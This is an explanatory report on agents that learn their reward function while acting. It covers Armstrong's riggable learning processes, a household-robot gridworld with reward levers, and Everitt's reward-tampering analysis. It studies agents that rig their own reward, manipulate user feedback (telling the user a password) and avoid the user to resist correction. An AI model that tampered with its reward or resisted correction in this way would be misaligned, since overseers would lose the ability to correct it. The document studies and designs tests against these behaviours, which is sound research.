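# When a learned reward is equivalent to a fixed reward function, and what that says about the reward actually received

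## Agents that learn their reward function while acting

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program or a robot) chooses actions, observes the results, and tries to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function is the rule that assigns reward to events, such as a point for winning or a small penalty for each second of delay. In the standard setting, a designer writes this rule before the agent starts, and it never changes. Other agents must learn their reward function from people's answers, comparisons or behaviour, and some do so while already acting to maximise it.

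An agent that learns its reward function while acting may affect which reward function it later takes to be correct, and a change of reward function can change the credit for work already done. According to *Reward function learning* (2018), by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, such an agent behaves exactly like one with a single fixed reward function if its present probabilities for the candidate reward functions equal the expected value of its later ones, and if those probabilities do not depend on its policy. The equivalence holds in expectation, so the reward received on a single run can still differ.

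### Rewards, policies and values

An episode is one full run of the agent's task, and it lasts T steps. At each step the agent takes an action a and receives an observation o. The history at step t is the record so far:

h_t = a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 … a_t o_t

Before the first action the history h_0 is empty. At step T it is complete.

A reward function R assigns a number to every history. R(h_t) is the reward for step t, and it may depend on anything in the history up to that point. The total reward for an episode is R(h_1) + R(h_2) + … + R(h_T).

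A policy π is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each action, after any history. Given a history and an action, the environment determines the probability of each possible next observation. Multiplying the action and observation probabilities over every step of a history gives the probability that the history occurs when the agent follows π.

With those probabilities one can take averages, and a value function is such an average. It is the expected total reward of following a policy from a given history onward:

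E[ Σ R(h_k) | h_t, π ], with k running from t + 1 to T

Reward and value can easily differ. A step towards a kitchen may earn no reward and still have high value because of the cooking that follows. The sum starts at t + 1, so it leaves out the rewards of steps 1 to t. When the reward function is fixed, those rewards are the same whatever the agent does next, so including them would not change any choice. This may not hold if the agent is still learning its reward function.

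### Why designers leave the reward function open

Writing a good reward function by hand is hard. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, compare it to designing the scoring system of a game. The designer usually starts with a simple proxy for what the user wants. The agent then finds an easy way to score well on the proxy without doing what the user had in mind, and the designer has to make the rule more complicated. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, give the example of a household robot that breaks things while cleaning, because it optimises only what its reward function includes and ignores whatever the designer forgot. Part of the difficulty is that the user has only an implicit understanding of the task (*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, 2018).

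People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not specify. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) traces reward modelling back to work that inferred a reward function from pairwise choices, in which a person picks the better of two stretches of an agent's behaviour. Work on large language models now dominates the field. Comparisons are only one kind of evidence. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan also count demonstrations and even what a person reveals by pushing a robot away or switching it off.

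An agent usually learns its reward function before optimising it. Armstrong and colleagues study an agent that does both at once, over a single life. Keeping a person involved while the agent acts is useful because that person can correct the reward function when the agent discovers an exploit. However, the agent can then gain by changing the person's feedback. They give the example of an algorithm that nominally asks a user for a secret password and indirectly earns reward when the user types it correctly, which gives the algorithm an incentive to tell the user the password.

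### The learning process ρ

Suppose there is a finite list of candidate reward functions. A learning process ρ is a rule that assigns probabilities to them, given a history:

ρ(R | h) = the probability that R is the correct reward function, after history h

For each history, these probabilities add up to 1. The agent's current belief about the reward function is ρ(R | h_t), and its belief at the end of the episode is ρ(R | h_T).

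Armstrong (2017), in *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning*, made this definition very permissive so that it would cover question-and-answer sessions, cooperative learning algorithms and plain observation of human behaviour, all of which end by giving some probability to each candidate. The definition therefore does not require ρ to track a fact, so a rule under which R becomes correct whenever the agent turns left is a learning process too. In the most general form, ρ may depend on the agent's policy as well as its history, although the two rules below do not depend on the policy.

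Armstrong and colleagues assume that the agent knows ρ and all the relevant probabilities, and that it uses them to select its policy. It may not know some hidden facts about its surroundings, but it assigns a definite probability to each possibility and updates these probabilities as observations come in. Any odd behaviour therefore comes from what the agent is maximising, not from inexperience.

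The 2020 paper writes n where this report writes T, and its reward functions assign a single number to the complete history of an episode. Its results also hold for reward functions that give a reward at each step. This report uses the step-by-step version because it lets us compare the reward for step 1 under one candidate reward function with the reward for the same step under another.

### History of the question

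Armstrong set out an early form of the problem in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), for agents that maximise a utility function (a score for whole outcomes). In one of his examples, an agent is at even odds between valuing cake and valuing death, and can produce either one cake or three deaths. It has worked out that a person would answer "cake" if it asked. Asking is worth 1 to this agent, while staying at even odds and producing three deaths has an expected value of 1.5, so it does not ask. Armstrong proposed a requirement called "conservation of expected ethics", under which no action may change the expected probability that a given utility function is correct. He found that this was not quite enough, and strengthened it to hold conditional on any fact. The Future of Life Institute records a workshop paper on incentives by Armstrong and Jan Leike, *Towards Interactive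 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, as a next step. In 2017 Armstrong, working with Leike and Laurent Orseau, restated the problem in the language of reinforcement learning. He commented under the 2017 post that the formalism added nothing in itself and was meant for use in later posts. In a separate pair of posts from April 2018, he gave the robot example and used the word "riggable" (previously "biasable") for learning that an agent can push in a chosen direction. The second of these posts contains the proof that connects a learned reward to a fixed one. In the 2020 paper, Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and Shane Legg worked out what goes wrong when a learning process is riggable, and tested it on simulated agents that ask a mother or a father whether to become a banker or a doctor.

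### A robot that can cook or wash

In Armstrong's 2018 example, which is small enough to work by hand, a household robot stands in the centre of a world of six squares. The square to the north holds two uncooked pizzas, and the square to the south holds one mud splatter. There is one square to the west and two in a row to the east, the second of which is the far east square.

On each turn the robot moves north, south, east or west. When it enters a square, it completes any task there, either cooking both pizzas at once or cleaning up the splatter. Walking into a wall switches the robot off and ends the episode. If this happens before step T, the remaining steps carry no reward or penalty. The centre square has a neighbour on every side, so the shortest possible episode is one move to a neighbouring square and a second into a wall.

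Nothing in this basic version is hidden or random. It has 37 situations, made up of the 36 combinations of six positions, three counts of uncooked pizzas (0, 1 or 2) and two states of the floor, plus one for "episode over".

There are two candidate reward functions:

- R_c, for cooking, pays 0.5 per pizza, so 1 for both.
- R_w, for washing, pays 0.5 for the splatter.

Both also subtract 0.05 for every turn that leaves the robot switched on. They subtract nothing for the turn on which it walks into a wall.

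If the designer simply gives a robot R_c, its best plan is to go north, cook, and walk into a wall. It earns 1 for the pizzas and loses 0.05 for one active turn, a total of 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. A robot given R_w should go south and then walk into a wall, for a total of 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. Cooking yields 0.5 more reward, so a robot with any say over its reward function has a reason to favour R_c.

The same arithmetic gives the totals for some longer routes, under each function taken as fixed from the start:

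| Route | Active turns | Total under R_c | Total under R_w |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, wall | 1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| South, wall | 1 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| North, south, south, wall (both jobs) | 3 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| East, east, west, west, north, wall | 5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| East, east, west, west, south, wall | 5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

A robot rewarded for only one job gets 0.10 less reward by doing both jobs than by following its own best plan. A trip to the far east square and back reduces the reward by 0.20, whichever reward function is correct. There is nothing to cook or wash there, so a robot with a fixed reward function would never go. A robot might go only because the visit changes its reward function or what it knows about that function.

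### The lever robot and the owner robot

What the visit does depends on the version of the example. Armstrong gives several, and two of them matter most here.

The lever robot has levers in its world that set its reward function. Entering the west square sets it to R_w and entering the far east square sets it to R_c. If the robot visits both, the more recent visit counts, so it can switch back and forth as often as it is willing to pay for the steps. In terms of ρ:

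- ρ(R_c | h) = 1 if the last lever square in h is the far east one;
- ρ(R_c | h) = 0 if the last lever square in h is the west one;
- ρ(R_c | h) = 1/2 if h contains neither.

The owner robot has no levers. Its owner stands in the far east square and already wants either cooking or washing. When the robot first enters that square, the owner tells it which. The answer settles the matter for good, and later visits change nothing:

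- ρ(R_c | h) = 1 if the owner has said "cook";
- ρ(R_c | h) = 0 if the owner has said "wash";
- ρ(R_c | h) = 1/2 if the robot has not yet asked.

In both versions, ρ(R_w | h) = 1 − ρ(R_c | h). Both robots therefore assign probability 1/2 to each function until they reach a lever or get an answer.

In this second world the owner's wish is hidden, so each of the 37 situations comes in two versions, one in which the owner wants cooking and one in which the owner wants washing. The robot can tell the two versions apart only from the far east square. They are equally likely at the start, and none of the robot's moves can turn one into the other. This kind of setting is called a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the next situation depends only on the current one and the action, but the agent sees only part of the current situation.

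The owner robot's starting 1/2 is a probability in the ordinary sense, a measure of ignorance about something already settled. It is harder to say what the lever robot's 1/2 is a probability of, because nothing is settled until the robot moves.

Suppose the lever robot and the owner robot each move two squares east, and the owner says "cook". Both have then incurred a penalty of 0.10, and ρ(R_c | h_2) = 1 for both. Only the lever robot could have predicted that result with certainty before it set off.

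## Choosing how to add up a reward that is still being learned

Suppose the lever robot first goes north and cooks both pizzas while R_c and R_w each have probability 1/2. It then walks to the far east square, where the lever makes R_c certain. The cooking might now count for 1, because R_c is the correct function and assigns 1 to two pizzas. It might count for 0.5, the average of the two candidates when the robot cooked. Or it might not count at all, because it is in the past and the robot can't change it.

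These ways of counting all lead to the same behaviour when an agent's reward function is fixed, but not when the agent is still learning it. "Total reward" is then ambiguous, and the designer has to define it before testing the agent for anything else. Whether the robot gains by pushing a lever depends on that definition. If the final belief sets the credit for the cooking, visiting the cooking lever afterwards raises the total; otherwise, the visit only takes up time.

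Armstrong's 2018 value function specifies which history supplies the beliefs that weight the candidate reward functions: the whole episode, the history so far, or the history up to each step. It also specifies whether the sum includes steps the agent has already taken. Armstrong compares this value function with three alternatives.

### Final belief, whole episode

Armstrong's own rule is to wait until the end, see what the agent has learned, and score everything by that:

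V(h_t, π) = E[ Σ_R ρ(R | h_T) × (R(h_1) + R(h_2) + … + R(h_T)) | h_t, π ]

Each candidate R gives a total reward for the whole episode, including the steps before t. The final-belief value, V, weights these totals by the final belief ρ(R | h_T) and averages the result over the complete histories that could follow h_t under policy π.

These are the values of some plans for the lever robot at the start:

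| Plan | Final belief in R_c | Final-belief value |
|---|---|---|
| North, south, east, east, wall | 1 | 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 |
| East, east, west, west, north, wall | 1 | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 |
| North, south, south, wall | 1/2 | 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60 |
| North, wall | 1/2 | 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45 |
| South, north, west, wall | 0 | 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35 |

The best plan is to cook first and then make it true that cooking was the job. This order saves a turn because the far east square has a wall beside it, so the robot can finish there instead of walking back. The robot also sticks to the plan after it has cooked and returned to the centre, because carrying on to the lever still gives 0.80 for the whole episode, while the best alternative, washing the mud and stopping, gives 0.60.

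### Final belief, future steps only

The ordinary definition of a value function leaves out the past, so a designer might naturally write this instead:

V_future(h_t, π) = E[ Σ_R ρ(R | h_T) × (R(h_{t+1}) + … + R(h_T)) | h_t, π ]

At the start there is no past to leave out. The robot therefore chooses the same plan as before and expects 0.80. The trouble starts after it has gone north and south. The only benefit of walking to the cooking lever is extra credit for the pizzas, and the formula has now dropped the pizzas from the sum. Standing in the centre, the robot has these options:

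| Next moves | Reward still to come | Credit for the first two steps | Whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| East, east, wall | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| South, wall | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| South, north, west, wall | 0.35 | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| West, east, south, wall | 0.35 | −0.10 | 0.25 |

The robot counts only future reward, so it prefers the two plans worth 0.35, in which it both washes the mud and pushes the washing lever.

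If the robot washes first, it changes its plan a second time. With the mud gone, pushing the washing lever could only increase the credit for washing it has already done, so the robot walks into a wall instead. Its final belief stays at 1/2, and the episode totals 0.60. If the robot pushes the washing lever first, it follows through on its plan, and the episode totals 0.25 because R_w gives no reward for the pizzas.

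A robot that could foresee all this might act early to restrict what it does later. In Armstrong's version, the robot immediately goes south and washes the mud, then pushes the cooking lever, and then cooks. That takes seven active turns and yields 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. The washing earns nothing under R_c, but it removes the mud that would later give the robot a reason to switch to R_w. Pushing the cooking lever before cooking would not be enough by itself. That would yield 0.75 if the robot then stopped, but with mud still on the floor it could collect another 0.30 by washing and switching to R_w. It might then finish the episode with as little as 0.05.

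### Current belief

A designer could also tell the agent to score everything by what it believes now:

V_current(h_t, π) = E[ Σ_R ρ(R | h_t) × (R(h_1) + … + R(h_T)) | h_t, π ]

Including past steps in the sum makes no difference here, because the current belief already gives each one a definite value that the agent cannot change by acting.

On the original map, a robot with this rule does both jobs in three active turns, earning 0.60, and never touches a lever. To show the problem, Armstrong moves the cooking lever into the pizza room and the washing lever into the mud room, so the robot cannot do either job without pushing a lever.

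The robot again plans to do both jobs for a reward of 0.60. Suppose it goes north first and cooks the pizzas. The lever then makes R_c certain, and R_c gives no reward for washing, so the robot walks into a wall and leaves the mud. The episode was worth 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45 by the robot's first belief, which is less than the 0.60 it had planned for. By its last belief, the episode was worth 0.95, the maximum possible.

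The rule doesn't determine which figure a designer should use. The same difficulty arises for agents whose preferences shift because of how they discount future rewards. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), it is no longer clear for such agents what it means for one policy to be better than another.

### The belief at each step

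The remaining rule scores each step by the belief the agent holds at that step and never revises the score:

R^ρ(h_k) = Σ_R ρ(R | h_k) × R(h_k)

V_step(h_t, π) = E[ R^ρ(h_1) + … + R^ρ(h_T) | h_t, π ]

The belief-weighted reward R^ρ assigns one number to each history, so it is itself a reward function, and V_step is its ordinary value function.

On the original map, this rule makes the robot do both tasks. It goes to the far east square, sets its reward to R_c, walks back, and cooks the pizzas for a reward of 1. Then it goes to the west square, sets its reward to R_w, and washes the mud for 0.5. Armstrong gives the time penalty as 7/20, but the plan has nine active turns, so the penalty should be 9/20. That matches his stated total of 1.5 − 0.45 = 1.05. Washing first and cooking second gives the same total.

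No plan can earn more than 0.95 under either candidate alone. The robot gets 1.05 only because its reward for the pizzas comes from R_c and its reward for the mud comes from R_w. Its nine turns are worth 0.55 if R_c scores them all and 0.05 if R_w does. It could have done the same two jobs directly in three turns, for 0.85 under R_c or 0.35 under R_w, so it wasted six turns whichever function is correct.

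### Why two of the rules make an agent abandon its plans

An agent is consistent over time if it will still prefer its current plan at every later history it might reach. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines this formally for agents that weight rewards by when they arrive. In its opening example, many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days they would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow.

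In one of their examples, an agent that looks only two steps ahead plans to wait one step and then collect a reward of 2/3. At the next step, waiting again looks better, so the agent waits forever and collects nothing. An agent that knows it will keep changing its plan this way may find it worthwhile to give up some reward to commit itself, much as the lever robot did when it washed the mud first.

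For a learned reward, consistency depends on whether the score of a complete history stays the same as the agent moves through the episode. Write G(h_T) for that score. Under the final-belief rule,

G(h_T) = Σ_R ρ(R | h_T) × (R(h_1) + … + R(h_T))

and under the step-by-step rule,

G(h_T) = R^ρ(h_1) + … + R^ρ(h_T)

The current step t appears in neither expression. At every step the agent is estimating the same quantity, with more information each time, so its value now is the average of its values one step later:

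V(h_t, π) = E[ V(h_{t+1}, π) | h_t, π ]

Suppose that π is the best policy at h_t, but that a different continuation would do better at some history h_{t+1} that π might reach. Switching to that continuation at h_{t+1}, and leaving the rest of π unchanged, would raise one term in the average and lower none. This would give a new policy whose value at h_t exceeds V(h_t, π), which contradicts the assumption that π is best there. The same argument applies at every later step, so an agent with either of these rules never has a reason to abandon its plan.

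With the future-only rule, the score does depend on t. When the agent moves from t to t + 1, it removes this term from the sum:

Σ_R ρ(R | h_T) × R(h_{t+1})

This term depends on the final belief, which the agent can still affect, whereas a past reward under a fixed function is already settled. For the lever robot in the centre, the dropped steps are worth 0.90, 0.40 or −0.10, depending on where it goes next. The robot took those differences into account at the start but ignores them two steps later. The step-by-step rule does not have this problem with past rewards, because R^ρ(h_{t+1}) does not change after step t + 1.

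The current-belief rule keeps every step in the sum but changes the weights on the candidates. On the map with the moved levers, the weights on R_c and R_w change from 1/2 each to 1 and 0 as soon as the robot enters the pizza room. Lattimore and Hutter proved a similar result for weights on time. An agent's discounting is consistent exactly when the weights it gives to future steps keep the same proportions to one another as it gets older. If those weights depend only on how far off a reward is, only geometric discounting is consistent, where each step of delay shrinks the reward by the same factor. They trace that special case to Strotz's 1955 work.

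### Armstrong's case for the final belief

Armstrong argues mostly by elimination. An agent that maximises the future-only or the current-belief value would want its later self to maximise something else, which he takes to rule out both. The step-by-step value passes this test, but it describes an agent that learns and unlearns its reward function before each piece of work, and he thinks this is clearly not what anyone means by learning a reward function. That leaves the value that applies the final belief to the whole episode.

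Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2020 that maximising expected reward under a learning process means maximising the reward given by the function the agent ultimately learns. On this view, an earlier belief matters only as an estimate of the final one.

Because their reward functions score only complete episodes, the final-belief, future-only and step-by-step rules all give the same value in their setting, and only the current-belief rule differs. Most of the disagreement between the rules therefore shows up only when rewards arrive along the way. (They also use the symbol R^ρ for the weighted average over complete episodes. Here it always means the step-by-step version.)

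Under the final-belief rule, the lever robot can still choose its own reward function. Compared with cooking and stopping at once, the trip to the lever loses 0.15 under both R_c and R_w, yet it raises the final-belief value from 0.45 to 0.80. Armstrong attributes this to ρ, not to the way the reward is added up. The robot learns nothing from the levers about what anybody wants, so when they are present, ρ works more like a part of the reward than like learning. If no action could shift the expected outcome of learning, the final-belief and step-by-step rules would agree (the proof is in a later section).

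This defence seems right to me for the levers, but it leaves open why the last belief should take precedence in general.

If a person's preferences change during the episode, the last belief may record only their last preference. The same problem arises with systems trained on human feedback.

### Everitt's case for the current reward function

Other researchers have defended the current-belief rule because it gives an agent nothing to gain from changing its own reward function. Bill Hibbard proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent will not choose to modify its utility function if it judges every change by its present function and changes itself only for a strict improvement.

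Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give the example of a chess program that plays through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. The command is perfect according to the new function but a poor move according to the old one, because a program whose utility is always 1 has no reason to win games. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of a modification and uses its current utility function to evaluate them.

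The fullest treatment is by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. Reward tampering means that an agent inappropriately influences the process that produces its reward. A standard agent in their model collects, at each step, whatever the reward function in force at that step pays. This is the step-by-step rule, applied to a reward program that the agent may be able to alter. Their remedy is to have the agent at step t evaluate the whole future with the function in force at t. Write S_k for the situation at step k and Θ_k for the reward function in force then. The objective changes as follows, with k running from t + 1 to T:

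Σ R(S_k; Θ_k) becomes Σ R(S_k; Θ_t)

They call this current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. It is the current-belief rule with the present mixture of candidates as Θ_t.

Everitt and colleagues accept that such an agent is inconsistent over time. It might spend several steps pushing rocks into a goal area and then, after a change of reward function, push them out again to make room for diamonds. They describe two ways to handle this:

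- A *TI-considering* agent (TI stands for time inconsistency) takes into account that its later actions will follow later reward functions. It plans backwards from the last step.
- A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if its present reward function would control all its later actions, although in reality it will not.

The difference matters on the map with the moved levers. A TI-ignoring robot expects to do both jobs, so it has no preference about which to do first. But it will stop after one job, so, measured by its initial belief, it ends with 0.45 if it starts north and 0.20 if it starts south. A TI-considering robot foresees that it will stop, so it chooses the pizzas.

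The main example in the 2021 paper is a grid with rocks, diamonds and a user. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the initial reward function rewards rocks. If the agent steps on the user's tile, the user corrects the function. Two other tiles let the agent itself change the rewards for rocks and diamonds. An optimal standard agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. A TI-considering agent avoids the user and the two tiles, and gathers rocks. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't avoid the user or touch the two tiles, and ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

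These results rest on two general claims about instrumental goals, meaning things an agent brings about because they lead to more reward. Both claims assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the reward it gives a situation does not depend on which reward function is in force. The first claim is that a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function. The second is that the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it, if the function also carries no information about how the world will develop.

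These assumptions can fail. An agent might change its reward function, if others can see it, to persuade them that the agent will cooperate. A TI-considering agent might change its reward function to learn from the user's reaction.

So the more foresighted variant is the one that resists correction. Everitt and colleagues leave the choice open, because it depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. Resistance to correction is a serious drawback in a system that is supposed to learn what its user wants.

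### A test in working agents

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) builds a version of this idea into standard learning algorithms. When the reward from a new experience differs enough from the predicted reward, the program trains two copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without. It then rates both copies using the agent's current reward model and value estimates. The agent learns from the experience only if the copy trained with it scores at least as well as the other.

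One of the seven tasks is a variant of rocks and diamonds in which a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10, while the true objective still favours diamonds. In ten runs of each task, the unprotected agents exploited the faulty rewards, while the protected agents reached performance close to that of agents trained on the true reward.

The protection depends on first giving the agent a set of experiences free of such exploits. In the task where Opryshko and colleagues removed this preparation, the protected agent did no better than the unprotected one. If the reward model already rewards the wrong thing, the check lets harmful experiences through. When the researchers instead dropped the check and froze the reward model after the preparation, the agent matched one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, so in most of these tasks it had little left to learn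 about its reward. The results support the current-belief rule as a way to protect a roughly correct reward function, but they provide much less evidence about an agent that starts out unsure what its task is.

### What the current-belief rule gives up

An agent that uses the current-belief rule has no reason to find out which reward function is correct. Suppose the robot can do only one of its two jobs, cooking or washing. If it asks first, it earns 0.75 when the owner wants cooking and 0.25 when the owner wants washing, an average of 0.50. If it cooks without asking, it expects 0.45, so under the final-belief rule it asks. Under the current-belief rule, the robot expects no benefit from the answer, because it scores both possible futures by the same even mixture of the two reward functions. The trip to ask would still subtract 0.20 from its reward, so it cooks without asking.

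Everitt and colleagues warn of this mistake in their pseudo-code. When an agent is learning what its user intends, the correct calculation includes what the agent would learn along each simulated future. They write that it is tempting to evaluate those futures with the best guess from the data so far, which accidentally produces a TI-ignoring agent.

They present such learning as a second solution to tampering, provided that the agent's actions cannot determine what it learns about. The agent can then plan for several possible reward functions and act carefully while it learns. But the approach depends heavily on the designer's assumptions about how the user's answers relate to what the user wants. If those assumptions are wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. It may also value information enough to get it by objectionable means, such as forcefully interrogating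 the user.

The proposed compromise applies the two rules at different levels. The agent scores the future by what its present learning process, ρ, would conclude, and it ignores the possibility that someone will replace ρ. In other words, it maximises V while holding ρ fixed. It then has a reason to learn but no reason to resist a replacement. If the learning goes wrong, the user can substitute a process that always returns the reward function currently in force. However, this protection covers only changes to ρ. If ρ lets the agent choose which reward function it returns by pushing a lever, an agent that maximises V will still push the lever.

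## Testing whether the agent can steer what it learns

The lever robot and the owner robot both change their beliefs by walking to the far east square, but the lever robot can choose which way its belief will move, while the owner robot can only choose whether to find out. A designer can test for this difference before running either robot, using only ρ and the probabilities the robot assigns to its observations.

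### The two conditions

Armstrong's test places two conditions on ρ. To state them, we let ρ depend for now on the policy as well as the history, and write it as ρ(R | h, π).

A learning process is *Bayesian* if its present probabilities equal the expected value of its later ones:

ρ(R | h_t, π) = E[ ρ(R | h_T, π) | h_t, π ]

This must hold for every candidate R, every policy π and every history h_t that can occur under π. An agent with such a process never expects to change its mind in a particular direction. If it expects its probability for R_c to average 0.8 at the end of the episode, that probability is already 0.8. The belief can still change a lot in a single run, as long as the possible rises and falls balance out on average.

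A learning process is *independent of policy* if

ρ(R | h, π) = ρ(R | h, π′)

for every R, every h and every pair of policies. Two agents with the same history then have the same belief about their reward function, whatever each of them plans to do next.

A process that meets both conditions is *unriggable*, and any other process is *riggable*. For an unriggable process we can drop π from ρ and combine the two conditions into one:

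ρ(R | h_t) = E[ ρ(R | h_T) | h_t, π ] for every π

π does not appear on the left side, so the right side must be the same for every policy. The agent may control how much it learns, but it can't shift the expected result towards one candidate.

*Probabilities, weights, sums* describes this requirement as conservation of expected evidence. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) gives an earlier definition for single events, in which an event is unriggable if, after any history, its expected probability is the same under every policy.

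### One lever rule, written two ways

The lever rule depends only on which lever the robot visited last, so it is independent of policy. It is not Bayesian, because the expected final probability of R_c can differ from its starting value, ρ(R_c | h_0) = 1/2. If the robot's policy is to walk to the cooking lever and stop, the expected final probability is 1.

One could object that such a robot should believe in R_c from the start, since it already knows where it is going. Armstrong raises this point in *Reward function learning* as a reason to let ρ depend on the policy. The designer can rewrite the rule so that the early belief anticipates the final one:

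ρ′(R | h_t, π) = E[ ρ(R | h_T) | h_t, π ]

Under this version, R_c has probability 1 from the first step if the policy ends at the cooking lever, and 0 if it ends at the washing lever. If the policy chooses the cooking lever with probability 0.7 and the washing lever otherwise, R_c has probability 0.7. The new rule is Bayesian by construction, but it is no longer independent of policy, because two robots with different policies can assign different probabilities to R_c before either has moved.

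No version can meet both conditions while keeping the same beliefs on complete histories. The Bayesian condition requires ρ(R_c | h_0) to be 1 for a robot heading to the cooking lever and 0 for one heading to the washing lever, while policy independence requires it to be the same for both.

Rewriting the rule also doesn't change the robot's behaviour. The final-belief value V uses ρ only on complete histories, where the two versions agree, so the robot still cooks and then visits the cooking lever.

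The owner rule meets both conditions as it stands. It depends only on what the owner has said, so it is independent of policy. Before the robot asks, its probability for R_c is 1/2. If it asks, the expected probability afterwards is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2, and if it never asks, the probability stays at 1/2. A policy that asks only some of the time averages these two results, which is also 1/2. After the owner has answered, the robot's belief no longer changes.

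### Working backward from complete histories

The definition mentions every policy, and there are usually far too many policies to try. Fortunately, it is enough to check single actions, starting from the end of the episode:

1. For every complete history h_T, write down ρ(R | h_T) for each candidate R.
2. Go back one step. For each shorter history h_t and each action a, average the probabilities over the possible next observations: Σ_o P(o | h_t, a) × ρ(R | h_t a o). Here h_t a o is the history h_t followed by a and o.
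3. Compare the actions. If two of them give different averages for any R, the process is riggable and the test is over.
4. If all the actions agree, check that their common value equals ρ(R | h_t).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until you reach the empty history.

Histories that cannot occur do not count.

With an episode of only two moves (T = 2), we can do the whole calculation by hand. The table gives the expected probability of R_c after the second move:

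| First move | Second move | Lever robot | Owner robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | East | 1 | 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2 |
| East | Any other | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| West | Any | 0 | 1/2 |
| North or south | Any | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The lever robot fails after a first move east, because continuing to the lever gives 1 and every other move gives 1/2. The owner robot passes after every first move. It also passes at the start, where all four moves give 1/2, which matches its current belief.

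Testing single actions is enough because a policy is built out of them. If no action changes the expected belief at any history, then no sequence of actions or random mixture of sequences does.

Armstrong and colleagues state the same property for the expected reward function, which is the average of the candidates weighted by their probabilities, such as 0.7R_c + 0.3R_w. For an unriggable process, this average is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next step equals its present value. When there are only two different candidates, the average determines the probabilities, so the designer can track either. With more candidates, the choice can matter, as an example below shows.

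A failure at step 4 is less serious than a failure at step 3. Suppose the owner rule gave R_c a probability of 0.9 at the start and 1/2 after the first move, whatever that move was. Every action would give the same value, 1/2, and only the starting belief would be wrong. The designer could replace 0.9 with 1/2 without affecting the robot's choices, since V does not depend on early beliefs. When different actions give different values, no change to the early beliefs can help. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define unriggability using complete histories alone, and then fill in the earlier beliefs from the value that is the same for all policies.

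The computation needed for the test grows quickly with the length of the episode. With four moves available at each step, ten steps allow just over a million sequences of moves, even before counting the owner's possible answers. A designer can often group histories together, if the groups keep everything that affects ρ or the next observation. In their experiments, Armstrong and colleagues needed only 36 situations, one for each combination of twelve positions and three possible beliefs.

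### Comparing policies in larger problems

When even the grouped histories are too numerous, a designer can run two policies and compare what the agent learns on average:

D(π, π′) = E[ ρ(R | h_T) | π ] − E[ ρ(R | h_T) | π′ ]

If D is nonzero for any R, the process is riggable. For the lever robot, the expected final probability of R_c is 1 if the policy is to walk to the cooking lever and 0 if it is to walk to the washing lever, so D = 1. Armstrong and colleagues use the same difference for the expected reward function, and describe it as an obstruction that must be zero for a process to be unriggable.

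However, D can be 0 for one pair of policies and nonzero for another. "North, wall" and "south, wall" both leave the lever robot at 1/2, because neither takes it near a lever. A designer who compared only these two would miss the problem.

It is better to look for policies that steer as hard as possible. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* points out that a function giving the probability of an event on each complete history is a reward function, and so is ρ(R_c | h_T). For each candidate R_c, a designer can therefore train one agent to maximize ρ(R_c | h_T) and another to minimize it. If the true maximum equals the true minimum for every candidate, then all policies give the same value and the process is unriggable. A gap between the two trained agents proves that the process is riggable. Training may miss the true maximum or minimum, however, so finding no gap is only as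 convincing as the search was thorough.

The test can also miss influence that the agent has only after rare histories. Suppose the agent can fully determine its reward function, but only after an event that happens once in a thousand episodes. For two policies that differ only after that event, D is at most 0.001. If the final belief is otherwise 0 or 1 at even odds, the standard error of D after half a million independent runs of each policy is about 0.001, as large as the effect. Starting the runs from the rare history would reveal the effect with far fewer runs.

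### The verdict depends on what the agent knows

The averages in the test use P(o | h, a), the agent's own probability for each observation. The result therefore depends on both the rule ρ and the agent's knowledge, and the same rule can pass for one agent and fail for another.

Suppose the robot already knows that its owner will say "cook", perhaps because it overheard a conversation, but ρ's probability for R_c stays at 1/2 until the owner tells the robot directly. Asking is then certain to raise that probability to 1, while not asking leaves it at 1/2. The process is now riggable, although the rule, the house and the owner are the same as before.

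More generally, let p be the robot's probability that the owner will say "cook". Asking leads to an expected belief of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, and not asking leads to 1/2, so the rule passes only when p is 1/2. The designer can repair it by starting ρ at p and keeping it there on complete histories in which the robot never asks.

Armstrong and colleagues show the same dependence in their example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and accepts the answer as final. The four possible worlds are BB, BD, DB and DD, where the first letter is the mother's answer and the second is the father's. The chance of ending up with the banker reward function is

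- P(BB) + P(BD) if the child asks the mother;
- P(BB) + P(DB) if the child asks the father.

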